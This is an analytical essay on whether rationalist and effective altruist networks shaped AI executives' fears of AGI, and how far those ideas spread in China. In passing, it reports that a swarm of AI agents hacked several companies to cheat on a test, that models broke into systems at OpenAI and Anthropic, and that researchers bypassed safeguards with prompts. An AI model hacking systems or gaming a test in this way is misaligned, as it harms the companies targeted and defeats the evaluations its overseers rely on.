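Ahmed found that many newcomers to AI safety had no attachment to effective altruism but still had to pass through institutions that its ideas had shaped. She told Overthink that the community had a canon made up of Bostrom's book, MacAskill's books and *The Precipice* by the philosopher Toby Ord. She and her colleagues feared that such a culture could crowd out other views of what makes AI safe.

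The study is of limited use for explaining the founders' views because it started with what the movement's donors pay for, which would lead it to people connected to the movement. It also has no comparison group of AI researchers who became worried some other way. The timing doesn't fit either, since Legg, Musk, Altman and Amodei had all encountered these ideas by early 2015, years before million-dollar prizes and most of the fellowships existed. The system Ahmed describes explains much better how the companies found their staff. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes up her concern about insularity and proposes that researchers publish their evidence and methods by default, so that outsiders can challenge claims that now rest heavily on trust and reputation.

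*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) measures the connections directly by mapping who writes papers with whom in AI safety and in AI ethics, the neighbouring field that studies harms such as discrimination. The analysis excludes everyone with only one paper, which leaves 4,564 authors, about 22% of the original set. More than 80% of collaborations are between people in the same field. This is consistent with safety researchers forming a separate community, although specialists in most subjects also write with each other.

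The sociology paper *A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, presented in August 2026, portrays the AI safety community as more open. Drawing on a map of collaborations and a reading of safety experiments and job advertisements, it describes AI safety as a trading zone between universities, companies, charities and governments, connected by people who belong to more than one of them. Both findings can be true, because a community can be closed to a rival field and open to the companies that hire from it. In Transformer's account, funders, researchers and company staff in the Bay Area often share offices, friends and partners. A chief executive there hears the case for alarm from his employees, whatever he read before he founded the company.

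## Did these networks create the founders' beliefs or attract people who already held them?

Sociologists have faced the same question about teenagers who smoke marijuana. These teenagers tend to have friends who smoke it too, but a list of friendships can't show whether the friends passed on the habit (influence) or smokers sought each other out (selection). In 1978 the sociologist Denise Kandel compared what pairs of teenagers did at the start and end of a school year, including pairs who became friends or stopped being friends in between. She found that selection and influence mattered about equally. Her method requires a record of what people were like before they met. Nobody surveyed the future founders of AI companies in 2005, so we have to piece together their earlier views from interviews, blog posts and emails.

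If the networks changed the founders' minds, there should be evidence that the founders knew little about the argument for AGI risk and worried little before they encountered these networks. People who came for unrelated reasons should also have become worried. If the networks attracted people who were already worried, the founders should have sought out others who shared their concern, and people who came for unrelated reasons should have kept their existing views.

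Selection can also happen later, when investors choose which founders to back, as Tallinn and Moskovitz did with Anthropic. Equally gifted founders who were not worried about the risks of AGI would have raised money elsewhere, and nobody would now be looking into their past ties to effective altruism.

### Which came first

Holden Karnofsky's shift from critic to supporter of work on AI risk, between 2012 and 2015, is the clearest change of mind on record. But neural networks, programs that learn from examples, suddenly became good at recognising images and playing video games in those years, and this progress may have partly changed his mind. He was also a funder, so his case is less direct evidence about founders.

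Dario Amodei's ties to effective altruists began with charity, so a shared fear of AI cannot have brought them together. He had that fear by 2016, which is consistent with their having influenced him, but his work also shaped his views in the meantime. From late 2014 he spent about a year at the Californian laboratory of the Chinese company Baidu, where speech recognition kept improving as he gave it more data and computing power. He has credited those experiments with convincing him that scale would take AI very far, and they contributed a good deal to his sense that powerful AI might be near. But his boss there, Andrew Ng, compared worrying about killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Amodei got the idea that AI would be dangerous from somewhere else, quite possibly from the friends he was living with by 2016.

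Shane Legg has said that a book by the optimist Kurzweil persuaded him around 2000 that human-level AI was likely within decades. Musk's alarm apparently came from Hassabis, not from Bostrom's book. Altman had published little about the danger before his 2015 post praising Bostrom's book, which suggests that Bostrom did influence him.

Several of these founders came to believe in AGI and in its danger through different influences. The networks seem to have attracted people who already took AGI seriously and convinced some of them to fear it. Altman's half-mocking tribute to Yudkowsky suggests that others first became interested in AGI through the network.

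Many people had contact with these networks without coming to fear AGI. Ben Goertzel, who directed research at Yudkowsky's institute, published a blog post in 2010 explaining why he didn't accept what he called its "Scary Idea". Larry Page, the Google co-founder, hired Kurzweil and knew Musk well. In *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, Roytburg (2026) reports that Musk testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026 that Page had called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital minds.

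The software engineer Sean Goedecke describes his own, milder case in *They really do think AI might kill everyone*. He recalls that a rationalist essay made him want to work in AI as a young adult, and that he went on to read all of Yudkowsky's million-word series on reasoning. The reading influenced his choice of career more than his beliefs. He remains conflicted about the danger, which still seems to him too silly to believe.

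### Executives who reject the alarm

If contact with the networks mattered, executives without it should be less worried, and many are. Jensen Huang, who co-founded the chip company Nvidia in 1993, came from electrical engineering and computer graphics. In September 2026 he called talk of extinction "complete nonsense" (Direct Message News, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang calls AI extinction talk 'complete nonsense'*, 2026). But he did have some contact with people who were worried, since he personally delivered one of Nvidia's first AI supercomputers to OpenAI in 2016.

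Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had more contact with these networks than Huang. Moskovitz, later the largest funder of AI safety, was his roommate at Harvard and co-founded Facebook with him. In November 2014 Zuckerberg invited Musk to dinner, where he and his researchers tried to talk Musk out of his fears about AI. Neither side persuaded the other. Eighteen months later *The New York Times* emailed Musk for comment on Zuckerberg's remarks that those fears were "hysterical" and that machines would stay subservient "unless we really mess something up". The email is in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a compilation of the OpenAI founders' correspondence. By 2025 Zuckerberg was promising "personal superintelligence" for everyone, so he had accepted that superintelligence was coming without sharing the fear that it would escape.

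Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Meta for years, understands neural networks as well as anyone. He told *The Wall Street Journal* in 2024 that talk of existential risk was "complete B.S." He argues that language models lack basic abilities that even a cat has, that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, and that engineers can build safe goals into machines as they build safety into aircraft. His disagreement is about the technology, and someone who had read Bostrom closely could share it.

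The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that AI was no more likely to come alive and kill people than a toaster. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published that year, he listed existential risk among the ideas he opposed and Kurzweil among his "patron saints". He had adopted the optimism of the singularitarian tradition without its fears about AI.

All four also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who trains AI, Andreessen's firm invests in AI start-ups, and strict rules could hurt both. LeCun's and Zuckerberg's company released its models for others to copy, which looks reckless if the models are dangerous. Business interests might therefore explain a person's calm just as well as a lack of ties does. Zuckerberg's case is the hardest to square with the theory that networks shaped these beliefs, because some of the most alarmed people in America had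 many chances to influence him.

### Hinton and Bengio

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with LeCun for their work on neural networks. Both became alarmed about AI late, after careers in universities and laboratories. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. Axios reports that he has put the chance of extinction from AI at 10% to 20%. It also reports estimates of up to 20% from Musk and a 25% chance from Amodei that things go "really, really badly". Hinton's estimate is much the same as theirs, though he had far weaker ties to the networks.

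Hinton's route was not wholly separate from these networks, however. In 2015 he talked with Bostrom at a scientific meeting in London, and Raffi Khatchadourian reported the conversation in *The New Yorker*. Hinton did not expect AGI before 2070. When Khatchadourian asked whether people could control it, he replied that less intelligent things had a poor record of controlling more intelligent ones. He therefore already doubted that people would stay in control eight years before he began warning the public.

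In early 2023, Hinton changed his estimate of when machines would become smarter than people. He had been looking for ways to run AI on less power and concluded that digital systems might learn better than brains do, because thousands of identical copies can immediately share whatever one of them learns. He told *The New York Times* that he had thought such machines were 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did.

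Bengio gives a similar account. He had known the arguments for years from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's book *Human Compatible* and from students such as David Krueger, but he had not taken them to heart. ChatGPT changed that, and he has said he began to think about the world his children and grandchild would live in.

Hinton and Bengio had both heard the argument and set it aside until the machines improved, which is roughly what Xu Zhijun of Huawei expects Chinese developers to do. Amodei also grew more worried as the technology advanced. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) notes two reasons he gave in his September essay, which were the prospect of AI that improves itself and an incident in which a swarm of AI agents hacked several companies to cheat on a test. But LeCun watched the same models improve and stayed calm, so the advances alone don't explain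 the worry. Having heard the argument beforehand may have made Hinton and Bengio readier to be frightened, though LeCun had certainly heard it too.

Milder worry is common among AI researchers generally. In the survey by Katja Grace and colleagues that Smith cites, the median researcher gave a 5% to 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad, depending on the wording of the question. The average was between 15% and 20%, because a minority gave very high figures. Thousands of researchers who had published at the main AI conferences responded, and most of them can't have belonged to the rationalist community. But only about 15% of those invited replied, and the organisation behind the survey, AI Impacts, grew out of that community. Giving a 5% estimate in a survey also shows much less concern than calling for the industry to slow down, as Amodei has.

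### What OpenAI's founders told each other

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made years of private correspondence public, which partly substitutes for Kandel's first measurement. The messages express a good deal of fear, much of it about other people. In February 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it had a "one mind to rule the world philosophy". In September 2017 Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's leading scientist, and Greg Brockman told Musk that their goal was to avoid "an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis might create one, and they had begun to fear that Musk might. In December 2018 Musk complained that humanity's future was in someone else's hands. An earlier release redacted the name, but the index of trial exhibits at Tech Emails gives it as Demis.

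The fear of an AGI dictatorship is different from Yudkowsky's, because a dictator's AGI would obey its owner. The founders had both fears. In January 2016 a correspondent sent Musk a post by the rationalist blogger Scott Alexander, published about two weeks earlier, which argued that publishing AI research openly was dangerous. Sutskever answered it in the rationalists' own terms. He argued that openness would help someone unscrupulous if AI made a "hard takeoff", a sudden leap far beyond human ability, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI. He concluded that OpenAI should share less as it got closer to AGI. For the time being he thought sharing everything was the right strategy, partly for recruitment, and Musk replied "Yup."

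Altman proposed in November 2015 that the board should have to approve the release of any technology that might compromise humanity's safety. Brockman wrote in January 2018 that OpenAI should not race at any cost, because "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". They didn't write these messages for the public, but their audience included Musk, who was providing much of the funding and was known to be afraid of AI. People who wanted his money therefore had a reason to sound afraid too.

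Brockman's private notes, which had no such audience, concern money. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) quotes an entry from September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" In 2026 Brockman testified that his stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's Lawyer Pushes OpenAI's Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Musk's lawyers picked the entries that hurt Brockman most, and he could have wanted a billion dollars while also fearing that AGI would end the world. He and Sutskever admitted to mixed motives in 2017, when they told Musk that they had let the idea of a financial return drive their decisions.

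The founders did not always know one another's motives. In the same September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman asked Altman how AGI connected to his political goals and whether it was "truly your primary motivation". They had worked with him for almost two years, and outsiders who try to infer his beliefs from speeches have much less evidence than they did.

At the trial in spring 2026, each side attacked the other's motives. Altman testified that Musk had wanted control of OpenAI and wanted it to pass to his children, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk presented himself as defending OpenAI's original safety mission. The jury didn't have to decide who had been sincere, because it found after two hours that Musk had sued too late. The judge then dismissed his claims, OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports.

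### Coxon, Hubinger and their colleagues

Jacob Coxon, 27, resigned in September 2026 after three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. In his resignation post, which more than 100 million people saw, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He also wrote that he had heard many executives and senior researchers express fear, and that the same people soften their language in the press to sound sensible. If he is right, American executives are hiding some of their alarm rather than exaggerating it, as people usually suspect.

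Coxon lost his Anthropic shares by saying so. He had been at the company for four months, and the shares would have vested after six, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He still owns shares in OpenAI, so he has a financial interest in the industry, but he publicly said that OpenAI was acting irresponsibly too.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon, writing, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" He put the chance at more than 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align a superintelligence. Hubinger came to Anthropic from Yudkowsky's institute, so he already had this worry when the company hired him. Hiring people who already share the worry may explain much of the agreement among Anthropic's staff. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports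 that Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, thought Anthropic's staff understood the danger well, while those at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes".

Samuel Marks, another team leader at Anthropic, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". His remark fits three explanations equally well. Senior people may have joined early because they were worried, they may have become worried after years among worried colleagues, or they may have seen more of the strongest models.

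Two months later, more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI gave a gloomier picture of the leadership. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop* that many employees no longer believed their companies' strongest unreleased models could be released safely. Employees, including researchers, feared that executives would put profits first, and several thought executives no longer appreciated how severe the risks were. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

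Marks and these employees can both be right if the most worried people are senior scientists rather than chief executives, or if the executives are worried but continue anyway. Mills's sources were anonymous, so they had little to gain in reputation, though frightened people are also more likely to talk to a journalist. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including senior researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Zuckerberg's Meta, signed a letter asking for tools to slow automated AI development. The letter is less exposed to that bias, and it has far too many signatories to be a publicity stunt.

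### Is the alarm a sales pitch?

The marketing hypothesis is strongest when it allows that the people warning about AI may be sincere. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, grants this and accepts that the risks may be real, but argues that the warnings still sell AI, intentionally or not. In his account, trillion-dollar companies need a product that seems to justify their valuations, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end civilisation. Richard Seymour, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), adds that such talk makes insiders' work seem supremely important and distracts from the damage AI already does.

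Investors seem to hear warnings about AI's dangers as a reason to expect more demand for it. Mandeep Singh of Bloomberg Intelligence explained the logic to Peck (2026), in *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries*. If AI is dangerous enough, companies and governments will have to buy AI to defend themselves. He said of the attention that talk of extinction was getting just before Anthropic's stock market listing, "That's what you want when you are doing an IPO roadshow."

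Fear also helps with hiring and regulation. In 2015 Altman was pleased that DeepMind, which was trying to lure away OpenAI's recruits, did not have "do the right thing" on its side, and in 2018 Brockman told Musk that "our biggest tool is the moral high ground". Andreessen draws a comparison with American Prohibition, when Baptists wanted alcohol banned on principle and bootleggers profited from the ban. He likens safety researchers to the Baptists and the heads of large AI companies to the bootleggers, because they would gain from rules that only they can afford to follow.

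Together, these points form another theory of selection. Founders start with varied views, and those whose sincere fears happen to attract talent, capital and governments' attention do well. After ten years, the founders who remain sound afraid, without anyone having lied.

Goedecke replies that people in this network were already writing in the 2000s that superintelligent AI could kill everyone, when there was nothing to sell and the idea sounded like pure science fiction. He thinks they have earned the right to be treated as sincere. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who regards the extinction scenarios as fantasies, still credits Coxon with helping to explain what people at OpenAI and Anthropic think.

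Some of what the companies' people say is also poor advertising, such as the statement that the company has no plan for controlling its future product. Fear can repel investors too. Paul Kedrosky, an investor, told Peck that some investors worried that talk of doom might lead the White House to take a share of the company. And if fear sold AI well, Huang would have every reason to spread it. Z.ai would have a similar incentive, since it sells similar models and listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026, but the concern it professes about human oversight is mild by Californian standards.

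The companies' actions are harder to interpret. When OpenAI slowed the release of its model Astra in August, Anthropic, despite its much closer ties to effective altruism, said it would not need to pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). By early September both had paused some training to investigate break-ins by their models. But Nolan reports that OpenAI began training a much more powerful model on August 28, so the slowdown delayed it less than it might seem.

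Marketing explains fairly well why warnings get louder before a share sale and why companies tolerate employees who talk about extinction. But it is a poor explanation of where the belief came from, since Legg, Yudkowsky and Bostrom held it long before anyone could profit from it. The hypothesis is most plausible for people such as Altman, whose first recorded warning came only months before he co-founded OpenAI.

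### Two companies and forty-seven models

If the networks shaped what executives believe, companies with early ties should build safer products. Concordia AI, a research organisation based in Beijing, has published a comparison of 47 leading models. It plots each model's capability against a safety score that covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons, manipulation and loss of control. The American podcaster Nathan Labenz discusses the results in Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*, recorded after he spent two weeks in China in July 2026. He accepts that American models have stronger safeguards on average, but he thinks OpenAI and Anthropic account for most of the lead. Anthropic sponsors his podcast, although he gives equal credit to OpenAI, its main rival.

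Two high-scoring companies can raise a country's average substantially. In an invented example, five American companies score 86, 84, 62, 60 and 58, and the Chinese companies average 56. The American average is 70, a lead of 14 points. Without the top two companies, it falls to 60, and the lead shrinks to 4 points.

Labenz finds the same ranking in the work of Adam Gleave, whose organisation FAR.AI tests how easily people can bypass models' safeguards with prompts. The safeguards on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were the hardest to bypass. Those on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok were easier, and those on Chinese models were easier still.

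Gemini and Grok do not fit a simple lineage account. Legg was writing about superintelligence before any of the other founders, and Musk was publicly alarmed before Altman was. If lineage determined the ranking, Google DeepMind and xAI would be near the top, and OpenAI would have slipped after its board lost its closest links to effective altruism following the failed dismissal of Altman in 2023.

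A defender of the lineage explanation could reply that Google owns DeepMind and merged it with another of its laboratories in 2023, so the founders' views may no longer decide how Gemini behaves. Musk wanted a chatbot that refused less than its rivals, and his own theory of safety relied on curiosity rather than safeguards. The tests also largely measure misuse by people, and someone who fears a machine escaping control may not care much whether it will explain how to pick a lock. These points are reasonable, but each allows a founder to hold the belief without it affecting the product. In that case, the comparison isn't evidence for the lineage explanation either, and the gap between American and Chinese models is weak evidence of what Chinese executives believe. A company's safety budget and the demands of its business customers might explain the ranking just as well.

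### One ideology or several?

The AI optimists and those alarmed by AI share some intellectual influences. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, and Émile Torres think the rivalry between the two groups is superficial. In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, they grouped seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Cosmists look forward to humanity spreading through space and merging with its technology.

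Gebru and Torres give three reasons for grouping these movements together. First, the movements share people and funders. Bostrom, for example, wrote on the Extropians' email list, co-founded an association for transhumanists and helped to inspire longtermism. Second, they share a hope that technology will remake humanity and fill space with vast numbers of happy beings. Third, they have roots in eugenics, the attempt to improve humanity by controlling who has children. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in the 1950s, was later president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Gebru and Torres argue that the movements inherited a habit of ranking people by intelligence.

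Gebru and Torres conclude that the race to AGI is an attempt to build a utopia. Amodei is alarmed and Andreessen is cheerful, but both assume that AGI will be almost godlike, and both views make building it seem the most important work in the world. Gebru and Torres would rather have AI systems with a defined purpose, which engineers can test, because nobody can test a machine meant to do everything.

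The argument explains why so many people who dread AGI are building it, which fear alone cannot explain. According to Goedecke, many of them believe that only an aligned superintelligence can secure humanity's long-term survival and that whoever builds the first one will be able to stop all the others, so they see it as their duty to build it quickly.

The same breadth makes TESCREAL a poor explanation of why executives disagree. If one ideology produced both Andreessen's manifesto and Yudkowsky's demand that governments shut down the largest AI projects, knowing that someone belongs to it barely helps us predict whether they are alarmed about AI. In 2023, Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who come from the left wing of transhumanism, responded to earlier versions of the argument by saying that it resembled a conspiracy theory and ignored people like them. Many effective altruists donate to fight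 malaria and have no interest in colonizing space. Even if Gebru and Torres trace TESCREAL's eugenic ancestry correctly, that ancestry does not show what Amodei believes now or whether he is wrong.

DeepSeek and Moonshot also complicate this explanation, because they are pursuing AGI too and nobody has shown that their founders came out of any of the seven movements. Either engineers can want AGI without this ideology, or the Chinese companies borrowed the ambition from the American ones, which would mean that at least part of the ideology has spread to China.

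## How far have rationalism and effective altruism spread in China?

Rationalism and effective altruism have followers in China, though the available counts suggest very few. Their ideas have spread much further, mostly through translated books and articles, so a founder in Beijing may have read Bostrom without knowing anyone who changed careers because of him. The lineage explanation assumes that Chinese executives never encountered the belief that advanced AI could be catastrophic, so testing it requires measuring the spread of these ideas separately from the number of members.

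### Counting the followers

Effective altruists regularly survey their own movement. In *EA Survey 2024*, 34.4% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% elsewhere in Europe. The remaining 20% lived in all other countries, including China, Canada, Australia and India. The survey also recorded where respondents came from for the first time, and found that many had moved to the United States or Britain. Because the percentages are based on residence, a Chinese student who joins a group in Boston is counted in the American share.

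LessWrong's surveys are smaller. *2022 survey results* covers 186 users and groups every country with three or fewer respondents under "Other", which was mostly Eastern European. A year later, about 550 people gave their country, and half of them, 274, lived in the United States. China was not among the top six countries, and France came sixth with 17 respondents, so China had at most 17. Per capita, the United States had at least 60 times as many respondents as China. But these questionnaires are in English and for people who follow English forums, so they miss anyone who reads the same essays in translation.

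In April 2023, Lao Mein, a LessWrong member living in China, wrote in *My Assessment of the Chinese AI Safety Community* that Chinese effective altruists had been trying to build a field for more than five years, "and I see no field". Lao Mein had looked through China's forums for rationalists, effective altruists and AI safety, and found that most of the people there were expats or lived outside China. Most posts were in English and repeated or translated Western ideas.

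The post named one significant organisation, Concordia AI, and one group doing technical alignment work, funded entirely by its founder. A member of that group replied that it was studying "ontological crises", which occur when an AI system's picture of the world changes so much that its original goals no longer have a clear meaning. The work was going slowly for lack of money. Another commenter fairly complained that the post offered almost no evidence and no links, although the surveys support its account.

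By late 2026 there was more activity, at least around AI safety. In *RL Reward-Hack Auditing for Chinese AI Safety*, CMLKevin and Sun (2026) say they have built one of the largest AI safety communities in China and that employees of AI companies often take their courses. They estimate that each of the main Chinese companies has only five to ten people working on alignment and reducing harm. They were looking for donations and research partners, which gave them a reason to stress both the size of their community and how few people work on safety inside the companies. Their students may also be interested in AI safety but not in effective altruism.

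Little of the money for AI safety work in China seems to come from philanthropy. In 2023 the country's main public funder of basic research offered to support six AI projects at 500,000 yuan each (about $420,000 in total). Two of the six eligible topics concerned the alignment or testing of large models. The largest effective-altruist foundation has given hundreds of times that total since 2024. Chinese companies and state laboratories probably spend more on safety than this scheme did, but their employees don't need to join a movement to get that money.

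### Translated books

Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near* was available in Chinese in 2011 and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in early 2015, within a year of the English edition. Effective altruists helped with later translations. According to gpcn's *working on global priorities and outreach in china*, a growing group of people interested in China and global priorities supported the Chinese editions of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* and Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. When Lao Mein begged readers never to translate Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel, a commenter replied that a Chinese version already existed and had pretty good reviews.

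The dates fit poorly with the lineage explanation. Zhipu (now Z.ai) was founded in 2019, and DeepSeek and Moonshot in 2023, so their founders could have read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in Chinese years before they started their companies. Unlike Amodei and Altman, they lacked a circle of friends, donors and job applicants who took the book seriously.

Some influential Chinese scientists did read the literature on AI risk. In 2021 the computer scientists Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen published a survey with colleagues of ways to keep AGI safe. The survey was based on *Superintelligence* and also cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Amodei had written with Christiano, Olah and others. Gao had lectured the Politburo on AI in 2018. Huang and Zhang Hongjiang, who then chaired the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, both endorsed the Chinese edition of Russell's book. Zhang is one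 of the Chinese figures whose alarm seemed to show that people could become worried without the American networks. His endorsement doesn't establish where his worry came from, but he had certainly encountered the argument.

*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gives more weight to common sense than to either movement. It reviews what several prominent scientists have said over the years and argues that they are reasonable people who noticed a danger, as people anywhere might. It also finds some of their views fuzzy, as if they had never been tested in an argument on LessWrong. They could still have read Bostrom, since someone can learn an argument from a book without belonging to a community that keeps challenging its weak points.

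Newer texts reach Chinese readers faster, but with cuts. AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* reports that Wall Street News, a large Chinese financial news provider, published nearly all of Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology*. It left out the paragraph that singled out the Chinese Communist Party as a threat but kept his general argument about misuse by authoritarian governments. In another translation, a headhunting firm changed "CCP" to "large state entities". A Chinese summary of "AI 2027", a scenario in which an AI race runs out of control, dropped everything about China. These changes, probably self-censorship by the translators, removed political content but left the warnings about AI largely intact.

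I. J. Good's idea has since reached *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, which warned in November 2026 that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. An executive in Beijing can now come across this claim without reading a foreign forum. jacquesthibs reports Matt Sheehan's view that this is the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative a Chinese outlet. However, the warning does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's opinion rather than a change of policy.

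### Why the movements stayed small

Effective altruists partly chose to go slowly. In 2018 Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, published *Why not to rush to translate effective altruism into other languages*. He mainly argued that first impressions are hard to undo. The movement had learned this in English, when early press coverage focused on the advice to take a lucrative job and give the money away. A clumsy translation of the movement's name or central ideas might give it the wrong associations and attract the wrong people, and anyone who later had a better translation would have to overcome the first one. Todd preferred to start with conversations among a few people who knew both the ideas and the culture.

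gpcn still considers it wise to avoid broad outreach that gets the ideas only roughly right. The obvious objection is that waiting does not keep a language empty. Fans, news sites and headhunters have translated what they liked, and careful people had no say in the result. Lao Mein's main explanation for the missing field points to another cost. China had too few people who could deal with both Western effective altruists and Chinese engineers, and a strategy that depends on such people will produce very little if nobody trains them.

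Chinese law would have made a faster approach difficult anyway. Since January 2017, a foreign non-governmental organisation that wants to work in mainland China has had to either register an office with the police, which requires an approved Chinese sponsor, or find a Chinese partner to file for permission to run a temporary activity. Either way, it may not raise money in the mainland or take part in political activities. An American charity can't simply pay a student to start a group at a Beijing university, as effective-altruist organisations have done elsewhere. The law treats exchanges between universities and scientific institutions separately, which may help explain why these ideas reached China mainly through professors.

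Domestic groups have their own obstacles. To register as an association, a group normally needs at least 50 individual members, an official sponsor and approval from the civil affairs authorities, who can refuse if a similar association already exists in the area. A dozen people who want to discuss existential risk cannot qualify. They can meet informally or start a company, but an informal group has trouble renting an office or accepting a grant. Students who organise around an ideal also take a risk, even if the state endorses it. In 2018 several leading universities pressured Marxist student societies whose members had supported workers trying to form a union.

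China blocks Google, YouTube, X (since 2009, when it was Twitter) and every language edition of Wikipedia (since 2019). Elsewhere, a curious teenager might first see a link to LessWrong on one of these sites. Many Chinese engineers get around the blocks, so the censorship mostly stops people from coming across LessWrong by chance.

OpenAI added another barrier by not accepting Chinese phone numbers when ChatGPT came out. Lao Mein thought the small effort of getting an American number was enough to put off casual users. Yoshua Bengio took the danger seriously only after he had tried ChatGPT, and fewer people in China were able to try it in early 2023. Lao Mein's acquaintances were mostly talking about how much worse Baidu's chatbot was.

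### Does altruism look suspect?

Lao Mein blamed the shortage of go-betweens, but also thought that altruism itself put people off. In Lao Mein's view, Chinese people think an American who goes to college to change the world is childishly naive, and they see little reason to give to charity. They look down on volunteering because they assume that anyone whose time was valuable would not give it away. Many also remember living on much less than they earn now, so they feel little pity for people who still do. Lao Mein did not object to ambition, and thought that scientists whose grandparents were peasants know the world can change.

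On this view, AI safety could spread in China if it were separated from effective altruism. Lao Mein said people there did not even consider the idea weird. Colleagues who heard about AI risk typically found it interesting, said they might change jobs if a company paid well for work on it, and then returned to their tasks.

One commenter cited a famous court case as an example of how helping a stranger in China can backfire, but did not claim to know whether people there avoid helping, or why. In Nanjing in 2006, an old woman broke her thigh bone at a bus stop, and a young man named Peng Yu took her to hospital. She sued him, and the judge reasoned that a stranger was unlikely to have helped so much unless he had knocked her over. An official said years later that Peng had admitted to a collision, but by then people had concluded from the case that helping was dangerous. After 18 passers-by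 ignored a dying two-year-old in 2011, 71% of respondents in an anonymous poll thought the passers-by had been afraid of getting into trouble. That suggests fear of blame rather than contempt for kindness. A 2017 law now protects people who help in an emergency.

A Chinese commenter who had not lived in the country since 2015 recognised some of what Lao Mein described but said it was far from universal, and knew many young people who believed in equality, freedom and altruism. The commenter had recently discussed AI safety in an interview with the magazine 三联生活周刊 (*Sanlian Lifeweek*). The interview drew more than 100,000 views on WeChat, China's main messaging and publishing app. WeChat stops counting publicly at 100,000, so the true audience may have been much larger. All the comments were positive, and a few readers got in touch because they were interested in effective altruism or AI safety.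 The positive comments are weaker evidence than the views, because publishers on WeChat choose which comments to display.

Two other replies also suggested there was an audience. A Western writer said a Chinese academic newspaper had asked him and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for an article on existential risk from AI. A Westerner who had done business in China thought senior officials, many of them trained as engineers, would listen to a technical argument about safety but not to an emotional appeal from foreign intellectuals.

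Charity is also more popular in China than Lao Mein's account implies. Tencent's annual giving campaign has drawn tens of millions of donors. However, they mostly give small sums to causes such as medical bills and schools. Such giving does not show that they would give up a career for people who have not been born yet, which most Americans would not do either.

### The translators of 2026

In October 2026, *On Social Reality in China* (alkjash, 2026) welcomed three recent efforts to spread rationalist writing and awareness of AI safety. These were Thoughts Memo, which publishes on Zhihu, China's largest question-and-answer site; Babel Translation, which announced its launch on LessWrong; and "Please Give Them a Chance", a LessWrong post by another contributor that argued for such efforts. alkjash hoped that this work would help prepare for an international pause in AI development, and warned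 of cultural differences that might hinder it.

The essay makes four claims:

- Social media fills every corner of Chinese life, in a form that Westerners would find as unpleasant as Chinese people find American junk food.
- Shame and "face", a person's standing in the eyes of others, are the main means of enforcing good behaviour.
- People tend to be deeply cynical about human nature and to value strength and competence above kindness.
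- Nationalism comes from a shared insecurity, rooted in the memory of defeat and humiliation by foreign powers.

If the third claim is right, many listeners will think an appeal to help humanity is foolish or a trick. They may also see a foreign request to stop building AI as an attempt to keep China weak, if the fourth claim is right.

alkjash labels all this "intuitions and anecdotes". The author left China at the age of four and relies on parents, other immigrants of their generation, and Chinese dramas, novels and games. The essay says that this probably gives too much weight to older people and to internet culture, that younger people have partly rejected these attitudes, and that readers with direct experience should correct it.

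It also roughly estimates the differences at about one standard deviation from the author's liberal, middle-class Western circle. If cynicism followed a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, about 84% of Chinese people would be more cynical than the average member of that circle and 16% less. In a population of 1.4 billion, that 16% is more than 200 million people. A movement with only thousands of active members in the West could find plenty of recruits among them. A difference in average attitudes might slow such a movement, but it can't explain why so few people joined unless something also kept the likely recruits from finding each other.

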